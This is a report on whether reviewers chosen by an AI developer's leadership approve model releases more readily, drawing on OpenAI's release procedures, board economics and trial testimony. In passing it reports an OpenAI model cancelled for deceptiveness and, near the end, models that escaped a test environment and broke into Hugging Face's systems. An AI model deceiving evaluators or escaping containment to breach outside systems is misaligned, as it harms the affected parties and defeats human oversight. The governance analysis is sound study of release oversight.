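# Do reviewers appointed by an AI developer's leadership approve its releases more readily?

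## How AI models are reviewed before release and who appoints the reviewers

Companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each major new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. People inside the company, and sometimes outside it, then judge whether the test results and the protections around the model are good enough for a release. The managers who want to release the model often appoint these reviewers. Reviewers may go easier on whoever appointed them, a concern that auditors and company boards have long faced. No public dataset compares the decisions of reviewers of AI models chosen by management with those of reviewers chosen in other ways. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fields where researchers could make that comparison, including auditing, arbitration, forensic science and medicine.

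In this report, a *release request* is a proposal, usually from a product or research team, to make a model available to users. A *reviewer* is any person or body that advises on, approves, delays or refuses such a request on safety grounds. *Leadership* means the chief executive and the senior managers who want or decide the release. A developer's *safety framework* is its published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what must be true before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares 12 such frameworks. All 12 include protections the developer applies at release, and nine set capability thresholds that trigger stricter treatment.

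### From safety tests to the board at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how a release request is handled from start to finish. It covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

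OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as large changes to existing models, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). In doubtful cases, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies. The review starts with a suite of automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report.

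OpenAI employs the people who run these tests, so management can regroup or dissolve their teams. In 2024, chief executive Sam Altman dismantled the team focused on AI safety (Fortune, 2024). The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

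The Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower and more expensive studies, such as trials in a biology laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes additions. OpenAI says the group will strive to make its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

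OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Members serve for one year and leadership may then reappoint them, so a member who hopes for a second year depends on the executive whose launches the group reviews. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so leadership's choice of chair can determine the recommendation when members disagree.

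The same executive makes the third decision, whether to release. Leadership accepts or declines the remaining risk, "informed by" the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation but not bound by it. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster." Leadership can decide without its participation, so the group has no formal power to delay a release.

The group's membership may matter even though OpenAI's leadership, which appoints the group, can also overrule it. OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decision and its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation. Overruling a warning would therefore leave a record that colleagues can read, which gives leaders who want to release a model some reason to prefer a group they won't need to overrule.

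The last stage is OpenAI's board of directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. When OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024, Fortune reported that Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. Less than four months later, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent board committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

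Under the 2024 terms, leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until its concerns are met, and the board can reverse a decision. Together, these powers let them halt a launch, which no one else outside leadership can do. Whether they use these powers depends on what the committee knows. The committee has regular contact with the safety and security teams, but its formal briefing comes from the leaders whose decision it is reviewing.

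OpenAI last updated this framework in April 2025, and its practice has since changed. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, refers to the 2025 text for details of who decides on a release. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the 2025 framework after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was still using that framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its newer practices.

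OpenAI's most recent description, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), requires one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before its public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, by contrast, the group assesses every covered release. The new phrase may just be loose drafting. If OpenAI means it literally, leadership would gain a say over which requests the group sees, in addition to its say over who sits in the group.

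### Ties, agreement and independence

When a reviewer approves what leadership wants, there are at least two explanations besides the model's being safe, and they need separate names. An *appointment tie* is a reviewer's dependence on leadership for being chosen, paid, kept or reappointed. Every member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has one. *Alignment with leadership* is agreement: the reviewer sees the risks and the goals as leadership does, whatever the reviewer's job depends on. (In AI research "alignment" usually refers to whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended. Here it refers only to people.)

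A person can depend on an AI developer for pay and position without agreeing with it. Jan Leike held a senior safety post at OpenAI, and Fortune described him as especially critical of the company when he left in May 2024. His case also hints that people who disagree strongly with their employer tend to leave, so a survey of current staff would not include views like his.

Few outsiders review AI releases, so it is harder to find a reviewer who agrees with AI companies without being tied to them. Scott Kupor, a US federal official and a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, is a partial example. No AI company appoints him or can dismiss him, but he does not approve releases. In an interview summarised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he argued against broadly slowing AI development because rival nations would carry on regardless. OpenAI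 and Anthropic reason in a similar way. Both have endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop at the same time, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. Kupor differs from the companies in that he also wants the government to check their safety claims itself.

An *independent reviewer* is someone whom leadership does not choose or pay and cannot remove. Many reviewers meet this strict standard only in part. Unlike the advisory group's members, the members of OpenAI's board committee are not company executives, but how independent they are depends on who appoints and removes board members.

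Reviewers can agree or disagree with a company whether or not they are independent of it in this sense. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

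Longer terms or protection from dismissal would weaken reviewers' ties to leadership, but would not help if leadership picked the reviewers because they already agreed with it.

### How other developers compare

At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the release decision with a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board. The officer therefore has a formal role in the decision, unlike OpenAI's advisory group. But the officer is an employee and so, like that group, is tied to the company's leadership by appointment.

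In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did the work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors, the staff who check whether a company follows its own rules. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also 0%. Only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described such a post in detail.

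The study assessed governance under six headings, including board oversight. The median company scored 20% across all six, and the study concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight are largely absent. It also found that most frameworks don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

These scores are based only on companies' written frameworks. A company may have auditors that its framework does not mention, or may promise a check that it never carries out. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice of any peer on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, compared with the median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas they examined. It would score only 39% on risk analysis, which suggests that the whole industry still lacks methods in that area. The youth of the field does not easily explain the governance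 gap, because naming a risk officer or an internal auditor takes no scientific advance, and other industries have done it for decades.

The Future of Life Institute had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies, not including Microsoft, on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which is now part of SpaceX, received an F. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing and only one concerns company structure, so the grades are less relevant to how reviewers are appointed than the category's name suggests. The institute assesses risk governance separately, under safety frameworks, so the table gives both grades.

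| Company | Who decides, or what assessors found missing | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leadership decides on the advice of a group it appoints; the board can reverse the decision | C | C+ |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive decide; reports go to the Long-Term Benefit Trust | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executives (Future of Life Institute) | C- | C |
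| Meta | Needs to establish audits of its framework (Future of Life Institute) | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | Mentions a role close to that of a risk officer, without a detailed description (Stelling and colleagues) | Not graded | Not graded |
| SpaceX/xAI | No procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a release decision (Future of Life Institute) | F | D |

The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI is to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto rather than an advisory role. This would not change who appoints the group's members, but it would probably make each appointment matter more, since a chief executive who can no longer overrule the group has more reason to care who sits on it.

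### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), described it as a voluntary scheme that relies on companies to police themselves. According to a Reuters report carried by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the accord has four layers. Each company is to put internal controls on its models and form an internal team to check whether the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator is to check this as well. An independent board committee is to oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the auditors and the internal team.

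Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. By the same date, it "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

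Under the reported terms, companies "hire" the auditor and "designate" the committee. The terms don't specify whether the chief executive or the directors should do the hiring, who may dismiss an auditor, or what would make an auditor or a committee count as independent. CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), likewise describes only audits by "an external firm" and reviews by each company's board. In his October interview, Kupor suggested that auditors could report their findings to corporate boards, with the government able to verify compliance. This suggestion leaves open who would commission the audit.

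The deadlines may partly determine who chooses the auditor, because the auditor is due a month before the date by which the board committee should aim to meet. A company that already has a working committee, as OpenAI does, could let the committee choose. At a company without one, management will probably have hired the auditor before the committee first meets.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presents the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary on the agreements, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), considers all four good choices. They have reputations of their own, but they are at most partly independent in the sense defined above, because the company they will assess selected them.

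## How appointment can change what a reviewer approves

A company that picks its own reviewers may get more approvals, even if nobody asks them to be lenient. Leadership may choose people who already share its views. Reviewers may depend on leadership for their pay or their next term, or come to feel that they belong to the team whose work they are judging. Reviewers who disagree with leadership may also leave, so those who remain agree with it more. (Leadership can also decide what information reviewers get, which would affect even a fully independent reviewer.) These effects can occur together, but they arise at different times and call for different remedies.

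### Choosing people who already agree

An executive who appoints a reviewer usually knows some of the candidates' opinions. Suppose two biologists are equally good at interpreting tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon. One would delay any model that gives a novice real help in the laboratory. The other thinks that textbooks already offer most of this help and that a delay would mainly benefit less careful competitors. An executive who agrees with the second biologist will probably consider them the better judge, and may appoint them in good faith.

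If appointment affects approvals mainly through selection, reviewers will be lenient from their first decision and will not become more lenient as their term nears its end. They would vote the same way in a secret ballot, because their votes reflect their own views.

When leadership selects the reviewers, the panel moves towards leadership's opinions, which aren't always lenient. A chief executive who worries a lot about biological weapons but little about cyberattacks may pick reviewers who are stricter than most specialists on the first and more lenient on the second. A comparison that pooled all their decisions could then show no difference between them and independent reviewers.

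### Pay, equity and the next term

A reviewer who depends on leadership for promotion may approve a model they think is unsafe if refusing could hurt their chances. In the economist Benjamin Hermalin's mathematical model of company boards (*Trends in Corporate Governance*, 2003), a board monitors the chief executive less if its directors have reasons not to "rock the boat", such as hoping for seats on other boards.

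Dependence can also keep panel members from learning what the others think. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, describe a 1998 model by Vincent Warther in which each director privately receives some evidence about the chief executive's ability. A director who reveals bad news risks losing the seat if most of the others disagree. On this reasoning, three members of a five-person panel could each have doubts about a release, assume that nobody else does, and vote for it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve renewable one-year terms, meets some of the conditions for this. The group keeps a written record of its reasoning, but that record would not include doubts that members kept to themselves.

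Staff reviewers may also own part of the company. At OpenAI, equity has often made up most of an employee's total pay. Until 2024, departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or they would lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024 according to Fortune, refused to sign, and the practice became public after the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote about it in Vox. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The amount of equity held by members of the Safety Advisory Group is not public.

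Equity gives a reviewer a reason to stop releases that would hurt the company, since a disastrous one could ruin it and make its shares worthless. But it gives much less reason to stop releases that would mainly hurt other people, because shareholders bear only part of the harm. Suppose a release would raise the company's value by 2%, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills thousands of people and bankrupts the company. A reviewer with $1 million in shares would gain about $19,000 on average by approving it (0.999 × $1.02 million, minus the original $1 million), a figure that leaves out the deaths.

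Equity also differs from the other forms of dependence because it doesn't require leadership to choose the reviewer. An employee elected to the panel by colleagues would own the same shares.

If appointment makes reviewers lenient mainly because they depend on leadership, they should be more lenient when they have more to lose. Leniency should be greatest for the launches leadership cares about most, shortly before reappointment, and when executives can see how each person voted. Former reviewers should also turn out to have been more worried than their votes suggested.

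### Belonging to the team

People who work together often come to treat the group's successes as their own. A reviewer who knows how many months the engineers have spent on a model may want it to succeed, and may read an ambiguous test result the way the engineers do. This can happen without anyone threatening or rewarding the reviewer. Hermalin lists personal ties between directors and the chief executive separately from the wish to avoid conflict. Adams and colleagues suggest that directors find it harder to monitor a chief executive with whom they have close social or professional ties.

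Unlike selection, identification with the team begins after the appointment and should grow with time. It could affect a sceptic chosen by outsiders, or an external assessor who spends months working inside the company. Job security would not prevent it. Long terms make reviewers less anxious about reappointment, but may strengthen identification by giving them more time to become attached to the team.

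The effect also depends on which group a reviewer feels part of. Someone who works in a separate safety department may identify with it and take pride in the problems it catches. The same person might become more lenient after moving to a desk among the product staff, even though the same executive sets their pay.

### When dissenters leave

A panel can become more lenient without any member changing their mind if its strictest members leave and people closer to leadership's view replace them. This can happen even if leadership pushes no one out.

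David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI shows how a company can lose a critic of its approach to releases. In his three and a half years there, Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches and helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected to the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable and that the failures were growing as models became more capable, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection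 and slower planning.

Robinson described the problem as cultural. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes a passage in which he wrote that the moment calls for a humility that doesn't come naturally to "people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence." If he is right about OpenAI's leaders, and they tend to appoint people like themselves, the departure of people like him would add to the effect of those appointments.

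OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also said it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Part of this reply is supported by OpenAI's decision on 28 September, days before the essay appeared, to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, reportedly said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Whatever effect earlier departures had, the remaining staff could still find a serious problem, and the company acted on it.

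Robinson's case is limited evidence for other reasons too. He oversaw safety reports, but he is not known to have voted on releases. He also stayed for 12 frontier launches, so a company may keep a dissenter for years before this route has any effect. His departure will make reviews more lenient only if his successor is less strict.

He called himself part of "a parade of former colleagues", and many people have left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned in May 2024, and Fortune named eight researchers who had left by that August. In 2026 the company lost its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, and dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, a reason unrelated to their views on releases.

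Counting resignations would overstate the effect, because people leave for many reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported two departures in the same week of February. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which has little to do with whether a model is safe to release. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic, wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", a complaint that may or may not concern releases.

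If appointment affects approvals mainly because strict reviewers leave, approvals should rise after they go, while each remaining reviewer decides as before. Panel members should also disagree less often, which outsiders could mistake for a sign that the models had become safer.

### Leniency and carelessness

A reviewer can approve an unsafe model because they tolerate too much danger or because they fail to notice it. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters.

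Suppose a reviewer examines each model and gives it a danger score. The scores of safe models follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0, and those of unsafe models follow one with a mean of 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The reviewer approves every model that scores below a cutoff.

The cutoff represents the reviewer's *approval threshold*, the amount of evidence of danger at which the reviewer stops approving. The distance between the two means represents *discrimination*, the reviewer's ability to tell safe release requests from unsafe ones, regardless of the threshold. The *approval rate* is the share of requests the reviewer approves.

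Take 100 requests, of which 80 are safe and 20 are unsafe, and three reviewers:

- A strict and careful reviewer sets the cutoff at 1. In a normal distribution, 84.1% of scores lie less than one standard deviation above the mean, so the reviewer approves 80 × 0.841 = 67.3 safe models. The cutoff is one standard deviation below the unsafe mean, and 15.9% of unsafe models score lower than that, which gives 20 × 0.159 = 3.2 unsafe approvals.
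- A lenient reviewer is just as careful but sets the cutoff at 2. This reviewer approves 80 × 0.977 = 78.2 safe models and half of the unsafe ones, 20 × 0.5 = 10.
- A careless reviewer keeps the cutoff at 1 but misses many of the warning signs, so that unsafe models score only 1 on average. This reviewer still approves 67.3 safe models, but now half of the unsafe ones fall below the cutoff, and 10 get through.

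| Reviewer | Cutoff | Mean score of unsafe models | Safe models approved (of 80) | Unsafe models approved (of 20) | Total approved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and careful | 1 | 2 | 67 | 3 | 70 |
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Careless | 1 | 1 | 67 | 10 | 77 |

The lenient and careless reviewers approve the same number of unsafe models, but the careless reviewer also refuses 13 safe ones, compared with two for the lenient reviewer. The careless reviewer therefore does more damage overall, but would seem much safer to someone who looked only at approval rates, because this reviewer's rate is 11 points lower.

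Equal approval rates can also be misleading. A careful reviewer with a cutoff of about 1.3 would also approve 77 requests, but only five would be unsafe, half as many as the careless reviewer approves.

A careless reviewer who was told to be stricter could get down to three unsafe approvals only by lowering the cutoff from 1 to 0, which would mean refusing half of all safe models. The company would then have good reason to complain that its safety review was obstructive, even though the underlying fault was that the reviewer was poor at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

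The numbers are only illustrative. Real danger scores may not follow a bell curve, nobody knows what share of release requests are unsafe, and one unsafe model may be far more harmful than another. Estimating a real reviewer's threshold from past decisions is also much harder than assuming one. But the difference between the two kinds of failure does not depend on these numbers.

Selection mostly affects the cutoff, since leadership can choose people who are competent but tolerate more risk. Dependence could affect either the cutoff or the effort a reviewer puts into finding problems. A reviewer who sees the danger and approves anyway has in effect raised the cutoff. In Hermalin's model, however, a less independent board applies the same standard as a more independent one when it decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, but puts less effort into finding out whether there is a problem.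 A reviewer who behaved like this would appear strict because their standard was demanding, but would find few serious problems.

Identification could also have either effect. If a reviewer gives colleagues the benefit of the doubt by taking half a point off every score, that has the same effect as raising the cutoff by half a point. If the reviewer explains away only the alarming results, unsafe models start to look like safe ones, as they do to the careless reviewer.

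Departures change which cutoff decides the vote. If five careful reviewers see the same scores, decide by majority vote, and have cutoffs of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, a model must score below 1 to win three votes. The panel therefore behaves like the strict and careful reviewer and approves about three unsafe models. If the two strictest members resign and nobody replaces them, a model needs two votes out of three, which it gets if it scores below 1.5. The panel now approves about six unsafe models, though no remaining member has changed their standard.

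### How past success can buy weaker oversight

The people who oversee an executive often owe their positions partly to that executive. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) tried to explain how company boards chosen in this way can still be effective. In their model, the board and the chief executive bargain over who fills empty seats, and the chief executive has more bargaining power when he or she seems much better than a likely successor.

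Adams and colleagues describe a company that operates for a time under its chief executive, after which the board uses the results to update its estimate of that person's ability. If the results are poor, the board can hire someone else. If they are good, the chief executive is hard to replace and can ask for more pay, a less independent board, or both. The board then decides whether to make the effort to gather more information about the chief executive, and may dismiss them if the news is bad. A less independent board is less likely to make that effort, so a chief executive who wants to keep the job would prefer such a board.

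The model predicts that boards will give up independence more readily than money. Directors already think their board is about as independent as it should be, so they lose very little from a small change. If their loss is the square of the distance from their ideal, for example, a change of 0.1 means a loss of 0.01, whereas a pay rise of 0.1 means a loss of the full 0.1. The new, slightly less independent board will also regard its own level as about right, so small concessions could add up.

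A chief executive's success can weaken oversight even if the board's independence stays the same. In Hermalin's 2003 model, the board starts with an estimate of the chief executive's ability, μ, on a scale where a replacement would score 0 on average. If the board investigates, it receives a new signal, y, and revises its estimate to (τμ + sy) / (τ + s), where τ is the precision of the old estimate and s is the precision of the signal. It dismisses the chief executive if the revised estimate is below 0, that is, if y is less than −τμ/s. The board therefore needs worse news to dismiss a chief executive with a better reputation.

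Suppose both precisions equal 1. If the chief executive's reputation, μ, is 0.5, an investigation has a 24% chance of leading to dismissal and raises the expected ability of whoever ends up running the company by 0.10. If μ is 1, the chance of dismissal falls to 8% and the improvement to 0.025. Doubling the chief executive's reputation makes an investigation only a quarter as valuable, so a sensible board investigates less.

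This would be reasonable if past success were good evidence about what the board needs to check, but for an AI developer it may not be. Strong sales show that a chief executive can build products people want, but they are weak evidence that the executive judges rare dangers well. Even a clean safety record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. A company that runs a 1% risk of catastrophe with each launch has an 89% chance of getting through 12 launches without one. Its leaders would then probably have a strong case for choosing their own reviewers, even though the next launch would still carry a 1% risk.

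Studies of real boards offer some support for the bargaining model but suggest the effect is small. *CEO-Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2019) followed the boards of listed US companies from 1918 to 2011. As the model predicts, boards became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, especially after good results. But the share of independent directors fell by only about 0.15 percentage points a year. At that rate, a board of ten would lose an average of 0.15 independent directors over a chief executive's decade in office.

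The study may underestimate the effect, because it counts directors as independent if they have never been officers of the company and don't share the chief executive's surname. A chief executive could replace a critical outsider with a friendly one without changing this measure. But Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, estimated a related bargaining model and found that most of the value being bargained over goes into the chief executive's pay. That leaves less room for successful executives to take their reward as weaker oversight.

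Graham and colleagues also found that a company's first recorded level of board independence was the strongest predictor of its level decades later. If AI developers are similar, the way a company first sets up its review may matter more than any gradual loss of independence afterwards. Their results on sudden deaths fit the bargaining model less well. When a powerful chief executive died in office, the company's shares did about 3% better than when a less powerful one died. If power came only from ability, investors should have seen the death as bad news. Their reaction suggests that some of these executives had become too secure in their jobs.

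### Which routes new rules could close

The simplest reform would let someone other than leadership choose the reviewers, such as independent directors or a government body. This would prevent executives from picking people who agree with them, but the new reviewers might agree with them anyway. Few people know how to test advanced AI models, and many of them have worked for the same handful of companies. Paul Christiano, the newest member of OpenAI's board committee, worked at the company from 2017 to 2021. His public criticism of the industry shows that a shared background doesn't guarantee lenient views. Changing who appoints the reviewers will not remove a belief that most specialists share, whether that belief is that releasing models gradually is the best way to make them safe or that the whole enterprise is reckless.

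Robinson proposes that AI companies rely more on safety experts from other fields, which would widen the pool of possible reviewers. An engineer from the nuclear industry is less likely to share an AI company's assumptions, but may also be worse at interpreting tests of an AI model. In the worked example, a reviewer who misses the warning signs approves as many unsafe models as a lenient one, so outsiders would probably do best alongside people who know the technology.

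Fixed terms that leadership can't renew or cut short would address reviewers' fear of losing their seats. Paying reviewers a set fee and barring them from owning the company's shares would also remove most of their direct financial interest in a launch. But they would still depend on the wider industry for their next job, which one company's rules can't change. The directors Hermalin describes avoid conflict partly to improve their chances at other companies, and an AI reviewer could likewise worry that a reputation for blocking launches would hurt their prospects.

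Appointment rules can't prevent reviewers from becoming attached to their colleagues. Moving reviewers between teams or seating them elsewhere may slow this attachment, but would leave them less familiar with the models. Appointment rules also can't stop dissenters from resigning, though they can determine who replaces them. A company could also give dissenters a reason to stay by letting them record their objections where the board will read them.

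Executives may respond to a new rule by seeking influence in other ways. Hermalin and Weisbach warned in 1998 that reforms would change little if they didn't affect the bargaining between the board and the chief executive. Graham and colleagues found some evidence of this after 2002, when US stock exchanges began to require that most directors be independent. Boards no longer became less independent the longer a chief executive stayed, but a long tenure became more strongly linked to the chief executive also becoming chair of the board. If an AI developer's leaders lost the power to appoint reviewers, they could likewise try to choose the panel's chair, set its budget, or decide which releases it reviews.

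## What reviewers are told, and the case for reviewers whom management trusts

Leaders who can't choose their reviewers may still decide what those reviewers see. Most of what a reviewer knows about a new model comes from reports by people who work for leadership. If a report leaves out the warning signs, an unsafe model looks like a safe one, and a diligent reviewer will do no better than the careless reviewer in the earlier example. Even a fully independent body can therefore approve unsafe models because it lacks information.

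The best argument for management-appointed reviewers is that colleagues may tell a trusted insider about problems they would keep from an outsider. The insider may then stop a launch that the outsider would have approved.

### Disputes over OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. Two disputes about the board came up in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive of abandoning the company's charitable mission. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026.

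One dispute concerns a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft released in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified about this release. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also raised it with an expert witness, according to a trial report carried by SarkariForms.

Further details come from journalists rather than sworn evidence. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker wrote that Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, learned of "the breach" when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, also states that he did not tell the board. Because Microsoft made the release,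 the episode is better evidence about what the board heard than about how OpenAI treated its own launches.

The other dispute is whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, needed a review at all. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

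Molo went further and alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. But Molo had asked Schizer to assume these facts, so Schizer's opinion is not evidence that the model was released without a review. Murati's statement, as reported, concerns what Altman told her about the lawyers.

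Other former directors described a board that heard too little. McCauley said in her deposition that "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis now works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

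Altman defended his honesty in general terms. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he first replied "I believe so", then changed his answer to "yes", according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. He said he had not heard McCauley's testimony. When asked about other accusations from board members, he mostly said he was unaware of them or asked Molo to point him to the testimony, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). OpenAI denied Musk's claims as a whole and said he was trying to harm a competitor. Press accounts of the trial contain no specific reply from Altman or the company on either safety-board dispute.

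An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati.

A third episode, also from journalists rather than the trial, shows how a director can check an executive's claim. In late 2022 Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that Helen Toner, another director, asked for the paperwork. In Hagey's account, Toner learned that the safety board had approved only one of the three. Toner could ask because Altman had told the board that approvals existed, whereas McCauley couldn't have asked for the papers on an Indian release she had never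 heard of.

### What OpenAI's safety committee knew in 2026

OpenAI's current Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but the public knows little about what the company tells the committee. The best test so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

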